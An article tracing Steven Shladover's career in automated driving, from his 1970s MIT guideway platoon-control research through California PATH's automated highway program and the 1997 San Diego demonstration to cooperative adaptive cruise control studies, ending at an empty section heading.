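# Steven Shladover's career in automated driving, from MIT to California PATH

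## MIT and eleven years in industry, 1973 to 1989

Steven E. Shladover is an American mechanical engineer who has worked on automated road vehicles since 1973. He began as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent eleven years in private industry, and in August 1989 joined California PATH, a transportation research program at the University of California, Berkeley, which he had helped to found. He retired from PATH in November 2017 but continued his research, and Scientific American's *Stories by Steven E. Shladover* puts his research career at more than 50 years. Over that time American engineers moved from small driverless transit cars on private tracks to highways with automated lanes, then to cars and trucks that follow one another by radio, and finally to driverless cars on public streets, and Shladover took part in each stage. The first intensive study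 of automatic speed and spacing control was already well along when he started. *Longitudinal Control of a Platoon of Vehicles*, a 1989 PATH paper, dates that work to the late 1960s through the mid-1970s.

### Training

Shladover earned all three of his degrees in mechanical engineering at MIT. The American Automatic Control Council's profile, *Steven E. Shladover*, gives his specialty as dynamic systems and control, the study of how machines respond over time to forces and commands and how feedback can steer that response. He also completed the coursework for a second doctorate, in transportation systems, which covered planning, modeling and evaluation. His research on vehicle automation started with his master's and doctoral theses, according to a speaker biography from the Transportation Research Board.

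The ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, on its page *Steven E. Shladover*, wrongly lists his bachelor's, master's and doctorate as electrical engineering degrees from Berkeley, where he worked. A curriculum vitae titled *Steven Shladover* and the control council's profile both list mechanical engineering degrees from MIT.

His writing from the 1970s reflects this double training. The Online Books Page's library listing, *More about S. Shladover*, includes a 1975 report for the Federal Railroad Administration on modeling the performance of intercity passenger transport. AcademicInfluence.com's list of his publications, much of which library and journal records support, adds a 1976 analysis of queues at service stations during gasoline shortages. He also wrote several papers from 1976 to 1978 on automatic steering for guideway vehicles.

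### Why guideways, and why so close together

Automated guideway transit uses driverless vehicles that run on their own track or lane. Its appeal in the 1970s was partly social. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on technical questions, and the foreword to its 1980 report *Impact of Advanced Group Rapid Transit Technology* cites growing traffic congestion, petroleum shortages and declining mobility for people who depended on transit. The technology also appealed to engineers. With no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers on the guideway, they could work on control without first building a machine that recognizes what is in the road.

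Automatic vehicle control consists of longitudinal control, which manages speed and spacing, and lateral control, which steers. Most of Shladover's best-known early work concerns longitudinal control, because spacing determines how many people a guideway can carry. Engineers often express spacing as a time gap, the time a following vehicle needs, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 15 meters per second (54 km/h), a 30-meter distance is a time gap of two seconds.

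Traditional transit safety practice required long gaps between vehicles. Under the brick-wall criterion, a vehicle had to be able to stop in time even if the one ahead stopped instantly. At 15 meters per second, a 5-meter vehicle that brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared needs 45 meters to stop. Each vehicle therefore takes up 50 meters of lane, and the lane carries 1,080 vehicles an hour. If each vehicle has only a handful of seats, that is few passengers for an expensive structure.

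A platoon, a group of vehicles driven close together under coordinated automatic control, can increase a lane's capacity. If nine vehicles travel 30 centimeters apart, with the full 45 meters kept only between platoons, the same lane carries about 5,260 vehicles an hour. The vehicles inside a platoon break the brick-wall rule. The argument for allowing this is that a very short gap leaves little room for a speed difference to build up. If a vehicle brakes 5 meters per second squared harder than its follower can, the follower hits it at under 2 meters per second when the gap is 30 centimeters, and at 10 meters per second when the gap is 10 meters. Passengers may feel the slower collision as a bump, but the faster one could injure them.

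### Keeping a platoon steady

When vehicles follow each other closely, a small slowdown can grow as it passes down the line. Traffic jams with no visible cause can start this way. A driver taps the brakes, the driver behind brakes slightly harder, and some way back the traffic stops. Suppose the leader of an automated line slows by 1 meter per second and each follower slows by 10 percent more than the vehicle in front. The eighth follower slows by about 2.1 meters per second. The thirtieth would have to slow by more than 17, so at a cruising speed of 15 it would stop. If each follower instead slows by 10 percent less than the vehicle in front, the eighth slows by only 0.43 meters per second. String stability means that a disturbance at the front of a line does not grow as it passes backward.

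The survey *State-of-the-Art of Longitudinal Control of Automated Guideway Transit Vehicles* (1978) sorts the designs of the period into three types. Block control keeps a vehicle out of any section of track that another occupies, as on a railway. In point-following, each vehicle tracks an imaginary moving point that the system assigns to it. In vehicle-following, each vehicle measures its distance from the one ahead and adjusts. Shladover chose vehicle-following, the only one of the three directly exposed to the braking wave.

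In a 1978 paper, Shladover showed by analysis and simulation that a platoon of vehicles already in formation, 30 to 60 centimeters apart, can be stable if each vehicle uses the platoon leader's speed as a reference as well as following the vehicle in front. His sole-authored *Vehicle-Follower Control for Dynamic Entrainment of Automated Guideway Transit Vehicles* (1979) built on that work and dealt with the harder case of vehicles joining and leaving a platoon at cruising speed.

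A textbook simplification shows why the leader's speed matters so much. Let each vehicle try to hold a fixed distance by setting its acceleration to *p* times its spacing error plus *q* times the speed difference from the vehicle ahead. For a disturbance that rises and falls at frequency ω, the spacing error changes from one vehicle to the next by a factor whose square is

(*p*² + *q*²ω²) / ((*p* − ω²)² + *q*²ω²).

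This is greater than 1 whenever ω² is less than 2*p*, so slow disturbances grow whatever the values of *p* and *q*. Shladover's solution adds a third term, *r* times the difference between the leader's speed and the vehicle's own. The *q*² in the denominator becomes (*q* + *r*)², and the factor stays at or below 1 at every frequency as long as *r*² + 2*qr* is at least 2*p*. This requires communication, since every vehicle has to receive the leader's speed. Letting the distance grow with speed can also stabilize the line, but it gives up the close spacing that made platoons worthwhile.

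Transit designers considered it essential to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because a sudden change throws standing passengers off balance. Shladover found in the 1978 paper that a jerk limiter can itself destabilize the platoon. The limiter delays the response to a large command, and the late correction can add to the oscillation it was supposed to remove. He studied the effect with describing functions, a technique that replaces a nonlinear component with an approximate gain and delay for a wave of a given size, and worked out how to avoid it. Caudill and Garrard had described a related problem in *Vehicle-follower longitudinal control for automated transit vehicles*. They showed that a cap on acceleration and braking can make a string of vehicles unstable even when a linearized analysis does not reveal the instability.

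### Joining and leaving at cruising speed

Shladover's terms for joining and leaving a platoon were "entrain" and "extrain". If vehicles join and leave while moving, none of them has to stop, and vehicles with different destinations can share a platoon for part of the way. But a joining vehicle starts many meters back and has to finish 30 centimeters behind the vehicle ahead, and one linear controller cannot handle both distances.

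A linear controller responds in proportion to the error, and the constant of proportionality, the gain, never changes. This makes it hard to choose a gain that suits both large and small errors, as some invented but plausible numbers show. At a gap of 30 centimeters, an error of 5 centimeters is serious and might call for a correction of 0.5 meters per second squared, which implies a gain of 10. With that gain, a vehicle that still has 20 meters to close would be commanded to accelerate at 200 meters per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. If the gain is instead set for a comfortable approach from 20 meters, at 1 meter per second squared, the 5-centimeter error produces a correction of only 0.0025 meters per second squared, which is too weak to prevent contact. A designer could clip the excessive command, but clipping is the kind of nonlinearity that had caused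 trouble elsewhere.

Shladover designed a nonlinear vehicle-follower controller whose gains vary continuously with spacing. The gains are low when the vehicle is far from the platoon, so it closes the gap gently. They rise as the gap shrinks, so the vehicle responds quickly and precisely once it is in formation. Because the gains change continuously, there is no jolt from switching between separate approach and following controllers. When a vehicle leaves the platoon, the same functions lower the gains as the gap grows.

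Shladover defined this control law in the paper and simulated a typical entrainment. He also simulated platoons of nine vehicles, whose responses showed what he called asymptotic stability, the property a controller needs to work in long platoons. Engineers now call this, in effect, string stability. Two additions brought the design closer to working hardware. A disturbance estimator inferred outside forces on the vehicle, such as those from wind or a slope, so that the controller could resist them. Shladover also showed how the controller could run on sampled, smoothed data, which is what a digital computer with imperfect sensors has to work with. All of the evidence came from simulation. It made a good case that the control problem had a solution, but it could not show whether the sensors, brakes and motors of the time would perform as the model assumed.

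The federal government published the larger study in 1979 as *Operation of Automated Guideway Transit Vehicles in Dynamically Reconfigured Trains and Platoons*, with MIT's mechanical engineering department as a co-author. Its parts covered applications, vehicle dynamics and system operations.

### What happens where lanes meet

In *Operation of Merge Junctions in a Dynamically Entrained Automated Guideway System*, Shladover (1980) called merges and intersections the main limits on capacity and the main sources of delay in a guideway network. He had presented an earlier version at a conference as *Simulation of Merge Junctions in a Dynamically Entrained Automated Guideway Transit System* (Shladover, 1979).

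The model had two input lanes and one output lane in a quasi-synchronous network, where vehicles travel in moving slots and resolve conflicts at each junction instead of reserving a whole route in advance. When two trains are due at the merge at the same time, one has to slip back to a later slot. Shladover measured performance by how many slots the trains slipped and how much distance they needed to do so. That distance sets the length of the ramps, and therefore how much concrete and steel they require.

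Unlike the fixed-length slots in earlier models, Shladover's could stretch to fit trains of different lengths and shift in phase. In simulation, they performed significantly better than conventional slots. He also introduced a "concatenating merge", in which trains arriving on separate lanes combine into one longer train at the junction. This 1980 junction design depended on the ability to form trains at speed, which the 1979 controller provided.

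The concatenating merge shortens the maneuver when two of the nine-vehicle trains from the earlier example reach the junction side by side. If one has to drop back a full slot, it loses about 92 meters, which takes 46 seconds at 2 meters per second below cruising speed and uses some 600 meters of track. If it only has to move in behind the other train's last vehicle, it loses about 48 meters and needs roughly 310 meters of track. In Shladover's simulations, the concatenating merge likewise kept maneuver distances relatively short even at very high traffic levels.

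Longer trains, however, required merges to operate at lower traffic intensities, which offset some of the capacity gained on the open lane. With longer trains, each conflict involves more vehicles at once, and each train needs a bigger opening. Concatenation seems likely to shift some of this difficulty to the next junction, since every successful combination sends a longer train there. The lane capacity calculated earlier, about 5,260 vehicles an hour, is therefore an upper limit that a real network with many merges would not reach.

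### Systems Control

By August 1989 Shladover had spent eleven years in industry, so he moved there in about 1978, when the guideway papers were coming out. He worked for Systems Control, Inc. and Systems Control Technology, Inc., the second in Palo Alto, California. He led the company's work in transportation systems engineering and in software products for computer-aided control engineering.

The second kind of software took over calculations that control engineers had done by hand or with programs written for a single job. An engineer enters a mathematical description of a machine, usually as matrices, and the program computes whether the machine is stable, how it responds at different frequencies and which controller gains would improve its performance. Systems Control Technology sold Ctrl-C, one of several commercial packages that were developed from the original MATLAB, a matrix calculator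 from the late 1970s.

Shladover's transportation work went beyond automation. In 1981 he published on validating models of rail vehicle dynamics and on the specification for a light, low-profile railcar for intermodal freight. By 1986 he was writing with E. H. Lechner and K. Lashkari about roadway-powered electric vehicles. In these systems, cables under the pavement carry alternating current, and its magnetic field induces a current in a pickup on the underside of the vehicle. The vehicle also has a battery for roads without cables, which is why one of the 1986 papers called it an "all-electric hybrid".

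The firm kept working on this technology as a PATH contractor after he left. Systems Control Technology's *Roadway Powered Electric Vehicle Project Parametric Studies* (1996) covers energy losses, construction costs and the rates drivers would have to pay for the system to break even. It also describes a problem at the test track in Richmond, California, where thermal expansion of the cables buckled the road surface and crews had to remove cables to repair it.

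Shladover saw electrification and automation as parts of one system. In *Roadway Electrification and Automation Technologies* (Shladover, 1990), which he published as PATH's technical director, he argued that powered roads would address pollution and energy use, while automatic steering and spacing would improve safety and allow far more traffic on existing roads. He expected considerably more benefit from developing all of these technologies together than from pursuing one or two alone.

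## California PATH and the automated highway program, 1986 to 1998

California built most of its freeway network between the 1950s and the 1970s. By the mid-1980s congestion was getting worse, the population was still growing, and the state transportation department, Caltrans, needed another way to add capacity. In 1986 it founded PATH with the University of California. In *PATH at 20*, Shladover (2007) calls it the first research program in North America to focus on what is now called intelligent transportation systems (ITS), the use of sensing, computing and communications to improve road and transit systems. PATH stood for Program on Advanced Technology for the Highway in 1991 and for Partners for Advanced Transit and Highways by 1996. Fishelson and Moura (2025) give the present name as Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology.

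The program started with navigation, automation and electrification. According to the history in California PATH's *Biennial Report 2018-2020*, the highest priority was to increase highway capacity enough to outpace growth, without construction that was too expensive for the state and too damaging to the environment. The founders also knew that California could not do this alone, because cars have to work in every state and manufacturers need a national market. PATH's people therefore went to Washington and to other states and universities to argue for a national program.

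Shladover's curriculum vitae, *Steven Shladover*, dates his work on founding PATH to the mid-1980s, when he was still at Systems Control Technology. His research on guideways and powered roads had given him experience in two of PATH's three founding subjects, automation and electrification. He joined the staff as a research engineer in August 1989 and was technical director by 1990. By July 1993 he was deputy director and manager of the vehicle control program, later called Advanced Vehicle Control and Safety Systems, and he was still deputy director in 2000. He also chaired the vehicle control committee of the Intelligent Transportation Society of America from 1991 to 1997, according to the control council's profile, *Steven E. Shladover*.

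California PATH (1996) reported about 50 full-time staff and some 65 state-funded projects, on which about 60 professors supervised more than a hundred graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Caltrans supplied about 80 percent of the program's funding. PATH favored research with large potential benefits because it reasoned that growth in travel would cancel out any small improvement by the time the state had installed it.

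Shladover and PATH's director, Donald Orne, spent two weeks in Japan in July 1993 and found that carmakers there took the program seriously. At Toyota, three corporate directors attended all day. Orne and Shladover (1993), in *Summary of Observations on July 1993 Study Tour to Japan*, also noted that Japanese engineers were concentrating on cars that needed no help from the road, because five rival ministries had a stake in the field and a self-contained car kept the engineers out of their disputes. They wrote that on purely technical grounds everybody would have preferred cooperation between vehicles and roads, on which PATH had based its whole approach.

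### Magnets, radar and radio

In *Automated vehicle control developments in the PATH program* (1991), Shladover and nine coauthors laid out the design. The coauthors included Charles Desoer, an authority on feedback theory, and J. Karl Hedrick, a mechanical engineer who worked on vehicle control. The group treated steering and spacing as two control problems. For each, they modeled how the car responds, chose the sensors and communications it would need, and derived a control law, the rule that turns measurements into commands.

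For steering, PATH buried permanent magnets along the center of the lane, four feet (1.2 meters) apart, and mounted magnetometers under the car's front and rear bumpers. From the magnetic field, the car's computer calculated each bumper's distance from the lane center to within a centimeter. The two distances showed which way the car was pointing. PATH also used the magnets to encode mileposts and the curvature and grade of the road ahead. Installers could place each magnet with its north or south pole up, which the computer read as a one or a zero, so eight magnets, in less than 9 meters of road, could store any of 256 values.

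Advance notice of a curve lets the computer begin to turn the wheel before the car drifts off center. At Westrack, a pavement test site in Nevada, automated trucks followed a buried cable that gave no such notice, and they overshot the entrance and exit of every corner, according to *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997). Magnets also work in snow and fog, where a camera can fail. But a car steering by magnets can go only where somebody has installed them.

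Spacing required two sources of information. A radar on each car measures the distance to the car ahead, and a radio link supplies the speed and acceleration of both that car and the platoon's leader. In simplified form, the control law sets a car's acceleration to

*p e* + *q* (*v*₁ − *v*) + *r* (*v*₀ − *v*) + *s a*₁ + *t a*₀,

where *e* is the spacing error, *v* is the car's own speed, *v*₁ and *a*₁ are the speed and acceleration of the car ahead, and *v*₀ and *a*₀ are those of the leader. The first three terms are the ones that gave Shladover's guideway platoons their string stability. The last two let a car respond to braking before the gap has visibly changed. If the car ahead brakes at 3 meters per second squared, the gap shrinks by only 1.5 centimeters in the first tenth of a second, which is hard to pick out of a noisy radar signal. The radios on PATH's later test cars sent a new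 reading every fiftieth of a second. A second stage of the controller then used a model of the engine and brakes to find the throttle or brake setting that would produce the acceleration the law called for.

An automated highway needs a way to manage overall traffic as well as control the steering and spacing of individual cars and platoons. Shladover worked on this problem with Pravin Varaiya, a Berkeley electrical engineer who later directed PATH, and they published *Sketch of an IVHS Systems Architecture* (Varaiya and Shladover, 1991). Engineers still divide the job into layers. Wang and Lim (2022) describe them in *Reliable and Efficient Broadcast Routing Using Multipoint Relays Over VANET For Vehicle Platooning*. The upper layers limit how many vehicles enter the network, set speeds and balance traffic across lanes. A middle layer arranges lane changes and the joining and splitting of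 platoons, and the lower layers handle steering, throttle and brakes.

### How many cars a lane can carry

PATH hoped that grouping cars into platoons would let each lane carry more traffic. For example, if platoons of eight 5-meter cars traveled with 6.5 meters between cars and 60 meters between platoons, each platoon would need 145.5 meters of lane, including the gap to the next one. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the lane would carry about 5,900 cars an hour, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary lane.

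Nearly all of the gain comes from platooning. If the same automated cars traveled singly, 60 meters apart, the lane would carry about 1,660 cars an hour, fewer than it carries with human drivers. The 60-meter gap between platoons meets the brick-wall criterion, since a car braking at 7.5 meters per second squared needs that distance to stop from this speed.

A similar calculation in California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* gives about 5,700 cars an hour at 65 miles per hour. PATH subtracted a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving, which left about 4,300, a little over twice the ordinary figure. PATH usually claimed two to three times today's capacity. The deduction matters because Shladover's merge studies had shown that junctions limit a network of platoons more than open lanes do. The flat 25 percent allows for that problem but does not establish how large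 it would be.

### The national consortium

Congress took up the idea in 1991 with the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, which required the US Department of Transportation (DOT) to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle and to have the first automated roadway or test track running by 1997. An automated highway system is a highway, or set of lanes, on which equipped vehicles drive themselves with help from one another and from the road. DOT went further than the law required, seeking a demonstration in 1997 and, within seven years, a detailed specification of one preferred system for the country.

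DOT created the National Automated Highway System Consortium (NAHSC), which started in October 1994. It had nine core members: General Motors, Delco Electronics, Hughes Electronics, Lockheed Martin, Bechtel, Parsons Brinckerhoff, Caltrans, Carnegie Mellon University and PATH. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent review of the effort, puts the planned federal share at about $20 million a year. As PATH's site program manager from 1994 to 1998, Shladover ran a team of 30 people and dealt with the other eight organizations. PATH led the work on modeling and analysis tools and had a large part in the demonstration.

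The consortium's computer models gave qualified support to the case for platoons. Platoons in dedicated lanes carried 2,300 to 11,000 vehicles per lane per hour, depending on their size and other assumptions, compared with 2,200 for human drivers. Automated cars traveling singly in dedicated lanes carried 1,500 to 5,000. Automated cars mixed with ordinary traffic added little capacity. The models left out trucks and any entrances or exits between the two ends of the road.

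The safety results were more mixed. At most traffic levels, platooned cars collided more often than automated cars that cooperated but drove farther apart, though fewer of the platoon collisions happened at high speed. When the modelers combined the number of collisions with their severity, platoons were safest only above about 3,500 vehicles an hour. There was therefore little reason to accept very short gaps except in heavy traffic.

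### San Diego, August 1997

PATH had tested a four-car platoon at highway speed in 1994, with 4 meters between cars. It prepared eight Buick LeSabres for the public demonstration from August 7 to 10, 1997. They ran 21 feet (6.5 meters) apart on a 7.5-mile stretch of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego, which had several thousand magnets in the pavement. More than 1,000 visitors rode in them.

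In each run, the platoon accelerated from a standstill to highway speed under automatic control, and then the second car's computer radioed a request to change lanes. The cars ahead of and behind it made room, the second car moved right, and the other seven closed the gap. After about a mile, the second car dropped back, returned to the original lane and joined the end of the line. All eight cars then slowed to a stop together. By PATH's figures, the spacing stayed within 10 centimeters of its target while the cars were cruising and within 20 during maneuvers.

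This was good evidence that the control problem had a practical solution. Standard production cars, each fitted with sensors, motors and a single 166 MHz Pentium computer, did at highway speed what Shladover had simulated for guideway vehicles in the 1970s. Passengers also found the ride comfortable. The apparent tailgating startled some at first, but most of them soon got used to it.

The demonstration was much weaker evidence that an automated highway would work. Concrete barriers separated the lanes from the rest of the interstate, and the organizers kept other traffic out. The lanes had no ramps along the way, so no car had to merge into moving traffic. PATH's cars did not demonstrate obstacle detection, because PATH planned to keep obstacles off the highway with barriers and inspections of vehicle loads. Nobody measured capacity, which would have required more than one platoon of eight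 cars.

The system also could not handle every failure without the driver. If the radio failed, the cars could increase their spacing to as much as 15 meters, but if a steering, throttle or brake motor failed, the system alerted the driver to take over. In studies for DOT in 1993 and 1994, engineers from several organizations, including PATH, had concluded that drivers must not relax completely, because a system that could cope with a wholly inattentive driver would be expensive. PATH's account of the demonstration cars, however, includes a photograph of one of its engineers reading a newspaper at nearly 40 miles per hour.

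The 21-foot gap PATH showed the public also weakened its argument that cars in a platoon are too close together to hit each other hard. If one car brakes 5 meters per second squared harder than the car behind it, the two can collide at a relative speed of about 8 meters per second (18 miles per hour) from a gap of 6.5 meters, compared with about 4.5 meters per second from a gap of 2 meters. PATH expected better control to eventually bring the gap below 2 meters, where the argument is much more convincing.

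Carnegie Mellon's team demonstrated almost the opposite approach on the same road. Its cars and buses used cameras and radar, detected obstacles, kept ordinary following distances and could share a lane with human drivers. Thorpe and colleagues attributed the difference partly to geography. The Bay Area had severe congestion and freeways wide enough to set aside a lane for automated vehicles, whereas western Pennsylvania had few congested expressways and safety was a higher priority there. They thought dedicated lanes in some ways simplified the engineering but made the social problem harder.

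The consortium never resolved that trade-off. In its own models, mixed traffic gained almost no capacity, yet many state and local officials doubted that they could pay for lanes reserved for automated cars, or defend them politically. California Senator Barbara Boxer, who took a test ride on a short track nearby, was enthusiastic about the technology, but when asked whether it was politically feasible, she replied "Maybe not today" (Stone, 1997, *California Senator Boxer "amazed" by computer-controlled car during freeway demonstration last week*).

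### Why the money stopped

DOT had begun to change its mind before the cars ran. In late 1996 it was already planning the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, a program for collision warnings and other driver aids that carmakers could introduce within a decade. It told the consortium about the new direction in spring 1997 and asked the Transportation Research Board for an independent review in June, as Menzies recounts in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*. In December, before the review was finished, DOT announced that it would withdraw its funding.

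Money was part of the reason. Federal funds had fallen short in two of the consortium's three years, and the 1991 act expired in late 1997 and was extended only temporarily. Cheon (2003), in *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)*, adds that DOT considered a full-scale system unrealistic for the time being because of operational and nontechnical problems.

The review committee, 15 experts led by Arden Bement of Purdue University, agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was far too short to settle on a national design when questions of liability, land use, emissions and public cost were still open. It also objected that the consortium made decisions by consensus, which slowed its response to changing budgets and priorities, and that DOT was both a member and the overseer.

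The Transportation Research Board committee's most damaging criticism was that DOT had asked the same organizations to evaluate automated highways and to promote them, and that they tended to play up favorable results. For example, the consortium had reported that land-use experts at a two-day workshop expected minimal effects, but the committee found no sign of such a consensus in the workshop's draft report. This is a reason for caution about the consortium's other findings, including the capacity and safety figures, which the committee said it could not assess comprehensively.

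The committee objected to the attempt to choose a system early and build support for it on a schedule, but it did not find that platoons were unworkable. Its members disagreed about whether automated highways might emerge in the long run, and they urged DOT to keep studying communication between vehicles and with the road.

### Shladover's case after the cancellation

Shladover continued to argue for automated highways in *What If Cars Could Drive Themselves?* (Shladover, 2000), an article for the University of California's *ACCESS* magazine. He described a commuter who presses a button at the on-ramp, relaxes while the car drives at full speed through rush hour, and takes over again at the off-ramp. He pointed out that driverless trains already carried passengers in Paris, London and Vancouver, and that airliners landed on autopilot. Given that experience, he wrote, cars under automatic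 control in their own protected lanes "should be a realistic goal for the next decade."

Shladover acknowledged that software engineers could not yet guarantee that such a complex program would always behave correctly. A commercial system would have to respond safely to every realistic failure with an untrained person in the driver's seat, whereas the demonstration cars had handled only the most common faults, with trained test drivers. The demonstration had also lacked the stations that would check each car on entry and each driver's readiness on exit.

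Even so, he suggested that the largest obstacle might be the perception that automated driving was harder and more expensive than it was. If politicians and executives thought it too futuristic, they would not invest, which would make their doubts self-fulfilling. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the software problem, or with the objections the consortium had heard from highway officials. The officials worried about paying for lanes that most of their drivers could not use, and a better opinion of the technology would not have resolved that concern. The ten-year goal proved too optimistic. Shladover later acknowledged, in *An Automated Highway System as the Platform for Defining Fault-Tolerant Automotive Architectures*, that automated highways had still not moved from the test track into public use.

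He had a better answer to the officials in *Progressive Deployment Steps Leading Toward an Automated Highway System* (Shladover, 2000), where he called the lack of a convincing deployment strategy the most serious challenge to the credibility of highway automation. A state has no reason to set aside a lane until there are equipped cars to use it, and drivers have no reason to buy the equipment until there is a lane. Shladover proposed starting with equipment that is useful on any road, then adding cooperation between vehicles and protected lanes in stages. He sketched separate routes for buses, heavy trucks and cars.

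Shladover had already outlined a three-stage evolution toward an automated freeway network in *Advanced Vehicle Control Systems (AVCS)* in 1990, before Congress had set any deadline. By 2000, carmakers in Japan and Europe were selling the first step in his sequence, adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses a sensor to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead. The next step was to let those cars communicate.

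## Cooperative cruise control, truck platoons and professional service, 1998 to 2017

After the national consortium closed, Shladover kept the automated highway as a distant goal and worked on steps that might lead to it. In *Conceptual Development and Performance Assessment for the Deployment Staging* (2004), VanderWerf, Shladover and Miller expected automation to reach trucks and buses first. Professionals drive and maintain these vehicles, the equipment adds proportionally less to their price, and heavy daily use pays it off sooner. A public agency can also obtain a separate lane for buses or freight more easily than one for equipped private cars. Cars would still bring the largest benefits because there are far more of them. For cars, the first step likely to do more than make driving comfortable was cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which adds radio data from vehicles ahead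 to adaptive cruise control.

Shladover was PATH's program manager for mobility, meaning how easily people and goods can move, until he retired. One of his projects, a large federal one, covered CACC, truck platoons and speed limits that change with traffic. Others dealt with traffic signals that adjust their timing using reports radioed from passing cars. According to the curriculum vitae *Steven Shladover*, his team found that the standard rules for collecting those reports needed changes to deliver the data sooner and trace each car's path more accurately.

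### What the radio adds

An ACC car uses radar or lidar, which uses laser light, to measure its distance from the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. Its computer has to infer braking from changes in speed because the sensors cannot measure it directly. The measurements are noisy, so the computer smooths them first, which takes time, and the engine and brakes add more delay. Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu (2014), in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*, give a total delay of 1.5 seconds for a high-performance car. Since each ACC car detects only the one in front, the fourth car in a line gets its first sign of the leader's braking 4.5 seconds late.

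In cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the car ahead broadcasts its speed and acceleration, as PATH's platoon cars did, along with the commands its computer is sending to the engine and brakes. The car behind can receive a braking command within a tenth of a second, before the car ahead has measurably slowed.

Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 meters per second with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, or 18 meters. The first slows to 20 meters per second, and the second copies its braking after a delay. The gap shrinks by 1 meter for each tenth of a second of delay. A delay of 1.5 seconds leaves only 3 meters, but a 0.6-second gap at the new speed is 12 meters. The second car has to brake harder than the first to restore the gap, and the next car has to brake harder still. A delay of 0.1 seconds leaves 17 meters, 5 more than the second car needs, so it can brake more gently than the first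 and the disturbance shrinks. A longer time gap would also provide some slack, but it would use up the road space that the radio is supposed to save.

Shladover and his coauthors called a line of cars using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) a "CACC string" and reserved "platoon" for vehicles that hold a fixed distance, as PATH's cars did in San Diego in 1997. Vehicles in a platoon need data from the leader, but a CACC car can work with data from just the car directly ahead. The driver of a CACC car still steers, so the system is Level 1 on the SAE scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and classifies how much of the driving a system does and under what conditions.

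### Would drivers follow that closely?

VanderWerf and his coauthors had simulated cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) and found that it could greatly increase the capacity of a lane if drivers were willing to use short gaps, but nobody knew whether they were. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2010) set out to measure that willingness using two Infiniti FX-45s that Nissan had supplied with factory ACC. The project did not have time for extensive changes to Nissan's control system, so PATH's engineers put their own computer between the sensor and the factory controller. This computer sent the controller false distances and closing speeds, calculated to make the car speed up or slow down as PATH wanted.

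Eight men and eight women from the general public took part. Each first drove an ACC car as their personal car for about a week and a half, including two days without ACC. They then commuted in the CACC car with a researcher on board, following the other Infiniti, which PATH provided as a lead car. The ACC offered time gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, and the CACC offered 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.

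The average gap setting was 1.54 seconds with ACC and 0.71 seconds with CACC, or about 45 and 21 meters at 65 miles per hour. With CACC, six of the men and two of the women used the 0.6-second setting most, and only one driver, a woman, mostly stayed at 1.1. The two systems' ranges overlapped only at 1.1 seconds, so some drop was inevitable. But the system returned to its longest gap each time a driver switched it on, so the drivers had to choose the short gaps deliberately.

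The conditions favored CACC, however. The drivers were following a car they knew to be part of the experiment, and they may have picked short gaps to stop other cars from cutting in. PATH did not ask them to drive the CACC car at dusk, at night, in heavy traffic or in bad weather. Because only two cars had radios, the computer never had to identify which of many broadcasting cars was directly ahead, a problem that engineers would have to solve before selling the system. The drivers liked CACC but gave no indication that they would pay more for a car that had it, and the benefit to traffic depends on how many people buy one.

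### From sixteen drivers to a freeway lane

In 2012, Shladover, Dongyan Su and Xiao-Yun Lu published a traffic simulation based on the drivers' choices. *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2011) gives the details. The simulated road was a single straight lane 6.5 kilometers long with a speed limit of 120 km/h. Cars of different types entered in random order for an hour, and each ACC or CACC car had a time gap drawn from the settings that drivers had used in the trial. The team ran each mix of car types three times and averaged the results.

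Adaptive cruise control (ACC) made little difference to traffic flow. The lane carried between 2,031 and 2,101 cars an hour whatever the share of ACC cars, compared with a nominal 2,200 for human drivers. With cooperative ACC (CACC) in every car, it carried about 4,000.

Most of the gain came only when many cars had CACC, because a CACC car can use its short gap only behind another car that broadcasts. If 30 percent of cars have CACC and they are mixed at random, only about 9 percent of all cars are CACC cars directly behind another CACC car. At 70 percent, the share rises to 49 percent. The team therefore simulated ordinary cars with an inexpensive radio that broadcasts position and speed, so that CACC cars could follow them closely too.

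| Share of cars with CACC | Cars per hour: 10% ACC, any others driven manually without radios | Cars per hour: all others driven manually with radios |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,065 | 2,123 |
| 30% | 2,170 | 2,395 |
| 50% | 2,389 | 2,685 |
| 70% | 2,662 | 3,041 |
| 90% | 3,389 | 3,624 |

A short calculation gives nearly the same maximum. At 120 km/h, a 4.7-meter car takes 0.14 seconds to travel its own length. Adding the average CACC setting of 0.71 seconds gives one car every 0.85 seconds, or about 4,200 an hour. The maximum therefore depends mostly on the gaps drivers chose, and it is only as reliable as the trial of 16 people those gaps came from. The new estimate was still an improvement on PATH's widely cited 2001 estimate, which assumed that everyone with CACC would choose 0.5 seconds. For a mixture of 80 percent CACC and 20 percent ACC, the estimate fell from about 3,500 cars an hour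 to about 3,000.

The simulation had no trucks, ramps or lane changes. VanderWerf and colleagues had tried to model several lanes but could not find values they trusted for how drivers merge and change lanes. In later simulations with an on-ramp, merging traffic cut capacity by up to 13 percent, though capacity still rose steeply with the share of CACC cars.

The 2012 model also used the same simplified control rule for ACC and CACC cars, which differed only in their time gaps. It left out the longer delays of real ACC, so it could not show how much a line of ACC cars would amplify braking.

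### Four cars on a public highway

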